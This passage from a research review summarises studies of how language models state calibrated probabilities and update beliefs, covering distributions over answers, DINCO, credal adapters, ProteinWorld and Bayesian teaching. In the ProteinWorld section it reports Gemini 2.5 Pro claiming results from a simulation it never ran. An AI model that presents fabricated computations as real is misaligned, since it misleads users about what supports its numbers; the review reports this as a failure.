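Accuracy hardly changed, so the lower ECE comes from better-calibrated confidence rather than better answers. Qwen3-4B improved more in absolute terms but remained badly calibrated on open questions. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, benefited less. Its average ECE over all five sets fell from 0.154 to 0.143 with two guesses and to 0.104 with a distribution.

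The averages combine an improvement on hard questions with a decline on easy ones. On MedXpertQA, where GPT-4.1 was right about 40% of the time, its ECE fell from 0.564 with one answer to 0.290 with a distribution. On MedQA, where it was right 94% of the time, its ECE rose from 0.053 to 0.073. At 94% accuracy, overconfidence alone could produce an ECE of at most 0.06, so the distribution must have made GPT-4.1 underconfident on some questions. DeepSeek-V3's ECE on MedQA also rose, from 0.029 to 0.096. Asking for a distribution seems to lower confidence in general, which helps most where confidence was far too high.

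A reply that gives a probability for every candidate answer is longer than one that gives a single answer, but it can save computation when a researcher samples many replies and combines them. On MMLU-Pro, this method matched the best Brier score of the strongest alternative with about a sixth of the computation.

### Considering alternatives or dividing by a total

There are two obvious explanations for the improvement. Listing the alternatives may bring up reasons to doubt the model's top answer. Or the sum rule may simply lower the top probability, because any probability given to other answers leaves less for the top one. The researchers changed parts of the request, and the resulting ECEs help separate these explanations.

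| Request | GPT-4.1, multiple choice | GPT-4.1, open | Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | Qwen3-4B, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 0.263 | 0.277 | 0.425 | 0.630 |
| All candidates, no sum rule | 0.223 | 0.175 | 0.391 | 0.435 |
| All candidates, outside code divides by the total | 0.109 | 0.125 | 0.145 | 0.302 |
| Full distribution | 0.136 | 0.100 | 0.202 | 0.331 |
| Full distribution without "None of the above" | | 0.126 | | 0.501 |

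On multiple-choice questions, rating every option without requiring the ratings to sum to 1 gave less than a third of the improvement that GPT-4.1 got from a full distribution, and about 15% of Qwen3-4B's. Asking Qwen3-4B for more guesses also did little to help. Its ECE on MMLU-Pro was 0.230 with two guesses, 0.233 with four and 0.216 with a guess for every option, but 0.091 with a distribution. But on open questions, listing candidates along with "None of the above" gave more than half of the improvement in both models, even when the ratings didn't have to sum to 1.

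Another test used a longer prompt that asked for one answer but told the model to consider alternative approaches and list its uncertainties. GPT-4.1's ECE on the clinical cases was 0.349 with this prompt, 0.263 with the ordinary single-answer prompt, and 0.030 when it gave a probability for every candidate answer. The improvement therefore requires asking the model to assign probabilities to the alternatives, not just to consider them.

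The sum rule can change the order of a model's confidences across questions as well as lower them, because the adjustment depends on the rivals' ratings. Suppose a model rates its answer 0.9 on two questions, and the rivals' ratings total 0.1 on one and 0.9 on the other. Dividing by the total leaves the first answer at 0.9 and lowers the second to 0.5.

AUROC measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, and it depends only on the order of the confidence scores. When GPT-4.1 gave a distribution instead of one answer on multiple-choice questions, its confidence became better calibrated and its AUROC rose from 0.648 to 0.760. When outside code did the division, AUROC rose similarly, from 0.680 to 0.750. For Qwen3-4B, a distribution lowered confidence and halved ECE, but AUROC rose only from 0.658 to 0.670, so the model's confidence was hardly better at identifying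 its errors.

Outside division had the best average ECE on multiple-choice questions, but only because of MedXpertQA. On MedQA and MMLU-Pro, both models had lower ECE when they made the numbers sum to 1 themselves. On open questions, outside division lowered GPT-4.1's AUROC from 0.733 to 0.674. This may be because the total depends on how many candidates the model lists, which may have little to do with how uncertain it is.

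### Answers the model cannot list

"None of the above" matters because a list of candidates may not contain the right answer. Suppose a model gives one candidate 0.3, another 0.2, and the remaining 0.5 to answers not on its list. Without that entry, it has to raise the two candidates to 0.6 and 0.4 to make the probabilities sum to 1, which doubles its confidence in both without any new evidence. Removing the entry raised Qwen3-4B's ECE on HotpotQA from 0.322 to 0.594. GPT-4.1's rose only from 0.170 to 0.211, probably because its lists contained the right answer more often.

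When the models were less confident on HotpotQA, they generally listed more candidates and gave "None of the above" a higher probability, as they should. But the pattern was erratic, and for both models the probability of "None of the above" dropped sharply among answers with 30% to 40% confidence.

Listing several candidate answers is harder still in mathematics, because a solution leads step by step to one result, and a model that has found it usually has no plausible second result to list. On olympiad-level problems from OlympiadBench, asking Qwen3-4B for a distribution lowered its accuracy from 73.4% to 67.0% and raised its ECE from 0.239 to 0.305. Asking for two guesses also reduced accuracy, to 68.4%. The request for a distribution interfered with solving the problems as well as with judging the solutions. After further training on mathematics, accuracy with a distribution rose to 74.0%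 and ECE fell to 0.205, so training can correct the failure, but a user who only changes the prompt should not expect this method to work on such problems.

### What a training reward scores

The researchers also trained models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many replies and learns to favour those with a higher reward. The reward combined correctness with a Brier penalty on confidence. After training, Qwen3-4B's average ECE on multiple-choice questions was 0.318 when asked for one answer, 0.261 when asked for two guesses and 0.180 when asked for a distribution. On open questions, the figures were 0.254, 0.153 and 0.093. Accuracy differed by less than one percentage point across the three requests.

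Most of the remaining advantage was on question sets the model had not trained on. It trained on MedQA for the multiple-choice tests and on HotpotQA for the open ones.

| Question set | In training | ECE, one answer | ECE, two guesses | ECE, distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Yes | 0.091 | 0.046 | 0.038 |
| HotpotQA | Yes | 0.054 | 0.045 | 0.029 |
| MMLU-Pro | No | 0.174 | 0.155 | 0.052 |
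| MedCaseReasoning | No | 0.454 | 0.260 | 0.156 |
| MedXpertQA | No | 0.688 | 0.581 | 0.451 |

Training can apparently fix single-answer confidence on familiar questions, but the improvement carries over to unfamiliar questions less well than it does with a distribution. The fix on familiar questions may also depend on the training set. When the researchers trained on MedCaseReasoning instead, the distribution was much better calibrated even on familiar questions, with an ECE of 0.104 against 0.355 for a single answer.

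The model writes a full distribution, but the reward depends only on whether the top answer is right and on its confidence, c. A right answer gets 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one gets −c². Any reply whose probabilities do not sum to 1 gets −1.

In the late-parcel example, Responses B and C both gave customs a probability of 0.50, so both have an expected reward of 0.25, even though only B divided the remaining probability correctly. This training therefore gives the model no direct incentive to answer like B rather than C, and a low ECE afterwards is evidence only that the model's confidence in its top answer is calibrated.

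*Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* reports a Brier score that sums the squared error over all the options. Training lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 0.387 to 0.347 on MedQA, from 0.452 to 0.435 on MMLU-Pro and from 1.190 to 1.124 on MedXpertQA. The top answer's squared error accounted for 0.032 of the 0.040 improvement on MedQA and 0.015 of the 0.017 on MMLU-Pro. The error on the other options fell substantially only on MedXpertQA, partly because the model chose the right answer more often. Even there, the trained model scored worse than if it had given every option the same probability, which always scores below 1.

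In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write three different answers with a confidence for each. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the three confidences. Response B's expected reward would be 0.793 and Response C's would be 0.752, so the probabilities given to the runners-up affect the reward.

On a diagnosis task where several conditions can count as correct, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the first answer was 0.01 for the model trained with the three-answer reward and 0.02 for the model trained on one answer and its confidence. The three-answer model listed more correct diagnoses, but its first answer was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

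On HotpotQA questions from which Puri and colleagues had removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs, the three-answer reward made calibration worse. The ECE for the first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 without that reward. The right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time, so the three confidences should usually have totalled far less than 1. The rules allowed a lower total, but the model kept making the confidences sum to 1, even after training. Scoring every listed answer does not help enough if the model treats its list as complete, which is the same error Qwen3-4B made without "None of the above".

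### Rating invented rivals one at a time

When a model writes all its probabilities in one reply, it can make them sum to 1 by arithmetic, as the advertising example shows, so the total doesn't show whether its beliefs were coherent. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, avoid this by having the model invent rival answers and rate each one without seeing its other ratings.

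When a model rates mutually exclusive answers separately, its probabilities often total more than 100%, and Wang and Stengel-Eskin use the excess as a warning. In their example, a model that lacks information about Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. They attribute this to suggestibility, meaning that when a model has little information about a subject, the presence of a claim in the prompt raises the model's confidence in that claim.

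The method, called DINCO, divides the rating of the model's answer by the total for the answer and its rivals. Suppose the model also gives 30% to 1985, bringing the total to 150%. Its confidence in 1980 then falls from 60% to 40%. If the total is below 100%, DINCO doesn't change the rating, since all the candidates may be wrong. A small separate model checks whether the claims conflict, so that two wordings of one answer do not count twice. On trivia questions, Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.240 with its original ratings, 0.171 after dividing by the total with this check, and 0.358 after dividing without it.

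DINCO then averages the result with sampling agreement. If the result for 1980 is 40% and 1980 appears in three of five sampled answers (60%), the final confidence is 50%. The two parts measure different things. In a test of 1,000 trivia questions with ten candidate answers each, the candidate Qwen3-8B was most likely to write was also the one it rated highest on only 592 questions.

On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that are difficult for large models, DINCO did much better than the usual ways of asking.

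| Method | GPT-4.1, ECE | GPT-4.1, AUROC | Gemini 2.5 Flash, ECE | Gemini 2.5 Flash, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) for one answer | 0.547 | 0.644 | 0.409 | 0.617 |
| Ten guesses in one reply, no sum rule | 0.338 | 0.632 | 0.535 | 0.566 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.220 | 0.750 | 0.170 | 0.748 |
| DINCO | 0.089 | 0.786 | 0.088 | 0.762 |
| DINCO without token probabilities | 0.161 | 0.605 | 0.079 | 0.697 |

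The last row is relevant to models that do not expose their token probabilities. In that row, DINCO still reduced ECE but was worse than sampling agreement at separating right answers from wrong ones. With Qwen3-8B on trivia questions, sampling agreement was less well calibrated even with 100 answers than DINCO was with five samples and five rivals.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin argue that rating candidates together leads to the same overconfidence as rating one answer. Their results support this only when the probabilities don't have to sum to 1, because they did not test a full distribution that includes "None of the above". It remains open whether such a distribution or DINCO works better on the same questions. DINCO also needs a separate request for each rival answer, and it corrects only the confidence in the chosen answer, so it too provides little evidence about full-distribution calibration.

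### Wrong options from the tester

A tester can also supply the candidate answers. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, asked six models the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, first without options and then with the right answer and three plausible wrong ones in random order.

| Model | Accuracy alone | ECE alone | Accuracy with options | ECE with options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 0.450 | 73% | 0.037 |
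| GPT-4 Turbo | 20% | 0.612 | 65% | 0.165 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8% | 0.750 | 47% | 0.320 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5% | 0.799 | 46% | 0.367 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 0.799 | 45% | 0.367 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 0.810 | 44% | 0.361 |

Showing GPT-4o the answer options more than doubled its accuracy but barely changed its confidence. For an overconfident model, accuracy plus ECE gives a rough estimate of average confidence, which for GPT-4o is about 80% without options and 77% with them. For GPT-4o mini, the estimates are about 83% and 79%. The options mostly made the questions easier, which brought the models' accuracy closer to their usual level of confidence.

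Chhikara always included the right answer among the options, which gave the models information that invented alternatives cannot provide. Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time. GPT-4o did better with the options on 1,569 questions but worse on 137, so options could also mislead. Because the right answer was never left out, we cannot tell from this experiment whether wrong options alone would make a model more cautious or give it more ways to be confidently wrong.

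### Returning several answers when none clearly wins

Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, give each answer a range of probabilities instead of the single probability that all the methods so far produce. They train five adapters (small sets of extra weights) for the same base model, using different settings and different samples of the training data, so that the adapters represent five reasonable ways to train the model. An answer's lower probability is the smallest that any adapter gives it, and its upper probability is the largest. The resulting set of distributions is called a credal set.

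The model commits to an answer only if that answer's lower probability exceeds the upper probability of every other answer. Otherwise, it returns every answer whose upper probability is at least as high as the largest lower probability. Suppose the adapters give customs a probability of 0.40 to 0.60, the carrier 0.25 to 0.35 and the warehouse 0.10 to 0.25. The model commits to customs, because 0.40 is higher than 0.35. If one adapter instead gives the three explanations 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20, the carrier's upper probability becomes 0.45 and customs' lower probability becomes 0.35, so the model returns both. It still drops the warehouse, whose upper probability of 0.25 is below 0.35.

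This rule detects disagreement between adapters, which differs from uncertainty about the answer. If all five adapters gave the same probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, the model would commit to customs and be wrong half the time. A user who wants to know which hypotheses are still plausible given the evidence would still need the probabilities.

Free-form answers need an extra step because adapters may differ only in wording. In one example, a passage about Diwali says that families prepare special holiday meals, and the question is what they make. One adapter gave "special" a probability of 0.938 as the first word of the answer, while another gave it 0.029 and gave a higher probability to the capitalized "Special". The model could not commit to an answer based on the first word alone. The method therefore has the adapters write out likely answers and group those with the same meaning.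 All the answers fell into one group, whose probability had a lower limit of 0.776, and the model correctly committed to it. To be cautious, the method raises every group's upper limit by the probability of the answers that were not written out.

On two sets of four-option science questions, three base models gave a single answer to 73% to 91% of the questions and were right on 90.5% to 98.4% of those. Averaging the adapters and answering the same number of questions was almost as accurate, and slightly more accurate in one of the six comparisons. The rule adds a way to decide when to give one answer and when to give several, without a tuned confidence threshold.

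The method was more cautious on free-form questions about a passage. The models committed to an answer on 31% to 48% of CoQA questions and were right on 91% to 96% of those. The sets of answers they considered possible contained the right one 87% to 90% of the time. For Qwen, those sets averaged about six answers, which may be too many to be useful. On trivia questions with a passage, the models committed to an answer on only 1% to 6%, even though their best answer was right 76% to 86% of the time.

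Manchingal and colleagues also replaced or altered the CoQA passages so that they no longer supported the answers. Commitment fell to between 4% and 8%, as it should. But only 22% to 33% of the committed answers were right, and the sets contained the right answer only 24% to 28% of the time. The five adapters share one base model, so when that model is wrong they can all give the same wrong answer, and the range around it will be narrow.

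## Identifying an invented protein from experimental results

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers knew which answer was right but not how probable the evidence made it. Filbry and colleagues built an artificial science, ProteinWorld, in which a program can calculate that probability. A model is given the results of up to six experiments and has to identify which of eight invented proteins a scientist has found.

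### The set-up and a reduced example

A language model makes up the names of the proteins, attributes and experiments, so knowledge of real proteins doesn't help. A program draws the numbers at random. Every protein has eight attributes. In the simple version, each attribute follows a bell curve with a known mean and variance, and each experiment reveals the exact value of one attribute. Filbry and colleagues generated five such worlds with eight proteins each and ran each world eight times, with a different protein as the true one each time, for 40 runs in total.

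The prompt gives the model all the means and variances, the prior and the results so far, and the model replies with a probability for every protein. A program then picks the next experiment that should reduce entropy most if the model's probabilities are right, so wrong probabilities may lead to uninformative experiments.

Three proteins from a small world in the paper, starting with equal probabilities, are enough to show the calculation. In the paper, an experiment measures the protein's "helix-torsion index" as −1.47. A hypothetical second experiment then measures its "fold elasticity" as −0.60.

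| | Xylocorein | Nebulase | Thalassogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Likelihood of the first result | 0.354 | 0.0122 | 0.00000002 |
| Posterior after one result | 0.967 | 0.033 | 0.000 |
| Likelihood of the second result | 0.176 | 3.39 | 0.183 |
| Posterior after both results | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.000 |

Each likelihood is the height of that protein's bell curve at the measured value. These heights are probability densities, so they can exceed 1, but only their ratios matter. The first result favours Xylocorein over Nebulase by 29 to 1. The second favours Nebulase by 19 to 1, because Nebulase's fold elasticity is nearly always close to −0.59 while Xylocorein's varies widely. Together, the two results favour Xylocorein by only 3 to 2.

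After the first result, Google's open model Gemma 4 31B, answering without reasoning, gave Xylocorein 0.643 and Nebulase 0.357. It had the right favourite but was far too unsure of it. If a scientist started from those probabilities and updated perfectly on the second result, she would put 91% on Nebulase, the wrong favourite. ProteinWorld avoids this problem by showing the model the original prior and every result each time.

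### Bets that lose whatever happens

Filbry and colleagues first checked whether models' numbers behave like probabilities. They searched models' answers to questions about future events for Dutch books, the bets described earlier that lose money whatever happens. The table shows three pairs of answers that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave in separate conversations.

| Rule | Events | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite total 100% | China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026; it does not | 35%; 88% |
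| A broader event is at least as probable as a narrower one within it | Russia controls at least 70% of Donbas at the end of October 2026; at least 75% | 60%; 80% |
| Two wordings of one event get the same probability | At least 1,000 deaths in direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027; a death toll of four figures | 3%; 10% |

A bettor can exploit the Donbas answers by selling the model a ticket on "at least 75%" for 0.80 and buying one from it on "at least 70%" for 0.60. Each ticket pays 1 if its event happens. If Russia controls 75% or more, the two payouts cancel out, and if it controls less than 70%, neither ticket pays. The model loses 0.20 in both cases, and 1.20 if the share falls in between, because it then has to pay out on the ticket it sold.

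The researchers tried ten scenarios per rule on each of three models. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, the bets succeeded in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked related questions in the same conversation, the bets succeeded in 10% of Gemini's scenarios and in one of Gemma's 30.

The failure rate in separate conversations probably overstates the inconsistency. The researchers sampled the answers with some randomness and counted even small violations, so a model whose answers vary by a few points would often fail the two-wordings rule. The paper also lists a violation where the two wordings differ in meaning. Qwen2.5-32B gave a 70% chance that a court would "block" restrictions on postal ballots and a 60% chance that it would "strike them down", which is coherent because a court can block restrictions temporarily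 without striking them down.

A model can more easily stay consistent within a conversation, where it sees its earlier numbers. ProteinWorld requires only this kind of consistency, because the model writes all eight probabilities in one reply.

### Answering at once and reasoning first

The researchers compared each model with two programs that apply Bayes' rule exactly. One program receives the same results as the model, so its posterior is the correct one given those results. The other uses its own posterior to pick experiments, as an ideal experimenter would, and comparing the model with it shows how much the model's errors worsened the final result.

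Five open models answered without reasoning. Within a few experiments, all five gave probabilities far from the posterior. By the end of the runs, the ideal experimenter's average probability for the true protein was at least 30 percentage points higher than any model's. The weaker models did no better than guessing. The newer ones often ranked the right protein first but gave it too much or too little probability, an error that a test of accuracy alone would have missed.

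Reasoning nearly eliminated the errors. The three newer models, two versions of Gemma 4 and one of Qwen3.6, came close to the exact posterior however many results they had, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal experimenter throughout. In the example above, it gave exactly 0.967 and 0.033. Its written working lists the proteins with their means and variances, calculates each likelihood, and rescales the products. The remaining errors were arithmetic slips or cases where a model reached its reasoning limit before finishing. The models also used thousands of tokens rechecking posteriors that were already correct.

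### When no formula gives the likelihood

In the hard version, attributes influence one another, and each experiment gives a noisy result that depends on at least two of them. The likelihood of a result is then an average over all the attribute values a protein might have, and no formula gives that average. A program can estimate it by Monte Carlo simulation, drawing thousands of random examples of each protein and averaging how well they predict the result.

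Gemini 2.5 Pro tried one such problem in three ways.

| Protein | Posterior (by simulation) | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

With reasoning only, the model correctly concluded that it needed a simulation. It could not run one, but it reported made-up results as if it had, and gave 85% to a protein that should have received 26%. This overconfidence is especially misleading because a user would think that a calculation supported the number. Gemma 4 31B avoided this error by recognising that it could not run code and approximating the answer instead.

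When the prompt told Gemini not to simulate, it reasoned from the attributes' average values and gave zero probability to two proteins that should have received a combined 42%. Those proteins' attributes vary enough to produce the observed results. This reply is more honest than the one with the made-up simulation, but those two zeros make it score worse. Its forward KL divergence is about 7 bits, with probabilities floored at one in a million, compared with 1.5 bits for the other reply.

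Gemini was the only model that Filbry and colleagues tested with code. Given a Python environment, it wrote a correct simulation with a million samples per protein, and its probabilities diverged from the posterior by about 0.001 bits. Across the hard runs, using code brought both this divergence and the gap between Gemini and the ideal experimenter close to zero.

### Twenty Questions with the model's own likelihoods

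ProteinWorld supplies the likelihoods, but most real problems do not. Filbry and colleagues therefore also used the game 20 Questions, in which a model identifies an animal from answers to yes-or-no questions. The game doesn't specify the probability that a capybara counts as "dangerous", for example, so they took the likelihoods from the model.

The researchers measured the model's beliefs in two ways. In the first, the model rated how well each candidate animal fitted all the answers so far, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to sum to 1. In the second, the model estimated the probability of a "yes" to one question at a time for a particular animal. The researchers multiplied these judgements together for each animal and rescaled the products. A consistent model should produce the same distribution both ways.

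Suppose only the kiwi and the platypus remain, with equal probabilities, and the answer to "Does it lay eggs?" is yes. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 for the kiwi and 0.30 for the platypus, which implies updated probabilities of 76% and 24%. If the model states those numbers, its update is consistent with its own likelihoods, so its divergence is zero and it passes. But platypuses do lay eggs, so the 0.30 is far too low, and the answer should have left the two animals about equally likely.

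A sensible model can also fail, because multiplying the probabilities of the answers assumes that they are independent for a given animal. Suppose a model is 60% sure that an animal is nocturnal, and the game includes both "Is it nocturnal?" and "Is it active at night?" Two yes answers multiply to 0.36, but the result should still be 0.60 because the second question repeats the first. Some of the measured divergence may therefore come from the researchers' calculation rather than the model.

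The researchers played the game with 40 animals. Without reasoning, the weaker models almost never ended up with the right animal. Reasoning sharply reduced the divergence in all three newer models, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

The newer models also seem to need less outside help. BED-LLM, a system that Choudhury and colleagues published in 2026, queries the model only about single answers and uses a program for the rest of the probability calculation. When Filbry and colleagues told the newer reasoning models to carry out the whole procedure themselves, the models did about as well as with BED-LLM.

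### Good arithmetic with poor likelihoods

Filbry and colleagues conclude that models with suitable tools could already make complex belief updates in scientific discovery. Their results support this where someone has already written down how probable each result is under each hypothesis. In medicine, history or fault-finding, deciding how strongly a piece of evidence favours one explanation is usually the hard part, and ProteinWorld leaves it out.

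Errors at that stage can make a model overconfident even when its arithmetic is correct. Suppose two explanations are equally probable, and a news report is four times as likely under the first as under the second. The report raises the first explanation's probability to 80%. A second report that copies the first should not change this, but a model that treats it as independent evidence multiplies the odds by four again and reaches 94%.

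Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, found evidence that models' likelihoods are a weak point. They compared several methods of having models update on evidence and measured how far each departed from Bayes' rule, given the model's own prior and likelihoods. With some methods the updates were nearly Bayesian, while with others the model seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. These rules of thumb often did better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation.

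If the models' priors and likelihoods were right, no method could beat Bayes' rule on average. Chen and colleagues therefore conclude from this result that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong. In the platypus example, a model that ignored its judgement about eggs and kept the two animals equally probable would have been less consistent but closer to the truth. Making a model follow Bayes' rule more strictly could therefore make its conclusions worse.

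Two other studies also found that models can handle evidence well in one respect without reaching a better conclusion. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent* (2025) reports that models' probabilities often got worse after the models received extra information. In *BayesBench*, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The larger models were better at inferring the hidden structure of a problem and sometimes matched the exact posterior, but this did not reliably improve their predictions of the outcome.

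### Choosing which evidence to gather

A program chose the experiments in ProteinWorld, but scientists have to choose their own. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, used a game to separate skill at choosing experiments from skill at interpreting the results. One of four buttons lights up red 90% of the time, the other three light up red half the time, and all four are otherwise green. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in some rounds, and then guesses which one is biased.

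Each button starts with a 25% probability of being the right one. If the player presses A and sees red, A's probability rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.5), or 37.5%. The best strategy is to keep pressing the most probable available button and to name the most probable one at the end, which succeeds 67.8% of the time. The 46 people who each played 100 games succeeded about 61% of the time, as did the best models.

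The researchers then calculated how often each player would have succeeded if it had always named the most probable button given the results it had collected. The gap between the ideal player's 67.8% and this rate is due to poor choices of what to press, and the gap between this rate and the player's actual success rate is due to poor use of the results. In eight models tested with and without extended reasoning, the reasoning reduced the loss from poor use of results by 10.9 percentage points, but the loss from poor choices by only 3.0.

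Several reasoning models used evidence at least as well as people, which fits the ProteinWorld results. But every model was worse than people at choosing which buttons to press, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one case. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost regardless of what it had seen. Near-perfect updating in ProteinWorld therefore doesn't show that a model would run a good series of experiments by itself.

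### Over-reaction and entrenchment

A model over-reacts when it changes its beliefs more than new evidence warrants, and it is entrenched when it changes them too little. Researchers can test for both without knowing the correct posterior, because a rational agent cannot expect its belief to rise or fall on average. If it expected new evidence to make it more confident, it should already be more confident.

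The button game shows why. After one red from A, the player gives A a probability of 37.5%. Another press of A has a 0.65 chance of red, which would raise A to 51.9%, and a 0.35 chance of green, which would lower it to 10.7%. The weighted average is 0.65 × 51.9% + 0.35 × 10.7% = 37.5%, the same as before the press.

A rational agent's average squared change in a belief p equals its average fall in uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p). Both are 0.039 in this example. A player who jumped to 75% after red and 0% after green would have an average squared change of 0.141 but an average fall in uncertainty of only 0.113. The difference of 0.028 suggests over-reaction.

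*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied these ideas to a more realistic search. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, searched seven datasets for the best protein variants, reaction conditions and materials. In one task, a model chose from 1,728 combinations of ingredients and conditions, testing five at a time and seeing the results before choosing the next five.

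The models did not state probabilities, so another language model read their written reasoning and estimated how likely they thought it was that each ingredient belonged to the best combination. These estimates correlated well (0.76) with beliefs the researchers inferred from the models' choices, but they are still indirect and noisy. Noise can look like over-reaction, because an estimate that is too high by chance will probably be followed by a lower one. Akke and colleagues found that the usual measures would label even a perfectly rational agent as over-reacting, and they corrected for this.

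After the correction, the models still over-reacted in every type of prompt. Their beliefs moved about three times as much after the first batch of results as after later batches, when their updates were closer to rational. It made little difference whether the prompt gave the real chemical names, replaced them with labels such as "ligand_1", or disguised the task as a choice among cars, trees and animals. So if anything, the models abandoned their existing beliefs about chemistry too quickly, rather than defending them.

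The models also kept proposing combinations close to those they had already tested. Their reasoning mentioned exploring in 92% of cases, but they avoided the most uncertain options. When the researchers removed past results from the prompt and let the models learn about them only through a statistical tool, the models explored more. This had no clear effect on performance, and no set-up clearly beat the best statistical method on average.

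An earlier study by He and colleagues (2025) found the opposite problem: when models reasoned repeatedly about forecasts or academic papers, their beliefs drifted back towards where they had started. Akke and colleagues point out that those models received no new data. The two results are compatible if models tend to entrench their beliefs when they only reason further and over-react when new results arrive. Gemma 3 12B's excessive response to an adviser who disagreed with it, described earlier, fits this tendency to over-react.

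Strategic games fit less neatly because the models receive new evidence every round. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had three open models infer things like an opponent's strategy or hidden card. They trained simple classifiers to read the answer from the models' internal activity, and the classifiers were usually more accurate than the models' stated answers. But the internal beliefs depended more heavily on the first and latest moves than on the others, and in long games they changed too little in response to new moves.

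In Ilanyan and Jain's *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Llama 3.1 70B estimated an opponent's poker hand. Its beliefs were closer to the probabilities implied by the cards alone than to those that also accounted for the opponent's betting. A bet is weak, ambiguous evidence whose likelihood depends on how the opponent plays, whereas a laboratory result is a number in the prompt. Models may respond too strongly to evidence that is easy to read and too weakly to evidence they have to interpret, but no experiment here directly varied how much interpretation the evidence required.

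### Training a model to imitate an ideal updater

Language models, at least small ones, can learn to update their beliefs better. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025), the model acts as a travel agent for a simulated customer. In each of five rounds, it recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and is then told which flight the customer preferred. For each feature, the customer may have a strong or weak preference in either direction, or no preference, and there are 624 possible customers.

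An ideal updater starts with all 624 possibilities equally probable, then revises the probabilities by Bayes' rule after each round, using the customer's choice. On new sets of flights, it recommended the right one 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Untrained models improved much less. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45% to 51%, and several smaller models stayed just above the 33% expected from guessing. People went from 39% to 47%. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untrained models often rely on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option.

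Qiu and colleagues then trained three small models on example conversations. In one set, the travel agent always recommended the flight the customer wanted. In the other, called Bayesian teaching, the agent made the ideal updater's recommendations, including the wrong ones.

| Accuracy after five rounds | Untrained | Trained on right answers | Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
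| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The ideal updater makes mistakes, but it is a better teacher than one that is always right because its guesses always follow from the evidence so far. The model can therefore learn how the guesses depend on the evidence. A teacher that is always right names the right flight even in the first round, when that depends on preferences the customer has not yet revealed. A model trained to do the same learns to give answers that the evidence doesn't support. Qiu and colleagues had predicted the ideal updater's advantage because they expected that imitating best guesses would teach a model to maintain uncertainty.

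The skill carried over to other tasks. After Gemma was trained only on flights, its accuracy rose from 37% to 66% at recommending hotels, and from 54% to 73% at recommending real products in an online shop. Training on correct answers raised these figures only to 53% and 61%. Training directly on the shopping task worked better than training on flights. But flight examples are easy to generate, while shoppers' possible preferences are too varied for anyone to program an ideal updater.

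The results with 500 human customers were more mixed. Untrained models did well from the start, because most people have predictable preferences such as lower prices, but they did not improve over the rounds. Models trained with Bayesian teaching did improve, and they also beat the ideal updater. This was another case where exact Bayesian updating with the wrong likelihoods did worse than an approximation. The ideal updater's calculation assumes that customers always choose according to their preferences, but real customers often chose flights that contradicted the preferences they had stated.

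Qiu and colleagues mainly measured whether the models chose the right flight, not whether they gave it the right probability. The trained models also gave more accurate ratings when a customer asked, for example, how much price mattered to him on a scale of 1 to 5, which is some evidence that their underlying beliefs improved too. The researchers did not try the method on reasoning models, which already updated almost perfectly in ProteinWorld without it. But those models were given the likelihoods, while a model acting as a travel agent has to infer what each choice reveals about the customer.

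## Problems with many valid solutions

ProteinWorld gave each model a complete list of hypotheses. Often a model has to generate the hypotheses itself, and it cannot assign probability to one it misses. Researchers can measure what a model misses with puzzles small enough for a program to find every solution.

### Causal diagrams that fit the same experiments

Evidence underdetermines a question when several hypotheses fit all of it. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces three kinds of underdetermined puzzle. In the first, the model sees the results of experiments on several variables and proposes diagrams of what causes what. Arrows run from cause to effect and never form a loop. Perturbing a variable changes everything it causes, directly or through other variables, and nothing else.

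Suppose there are three variables, A, B and C. An experimenter perturbs A, and both B and C change. Of the 25 possible diagrams, five fit this result.

| Diagram | Arrows | What else changes if B is perturbed |
|---|---|---|
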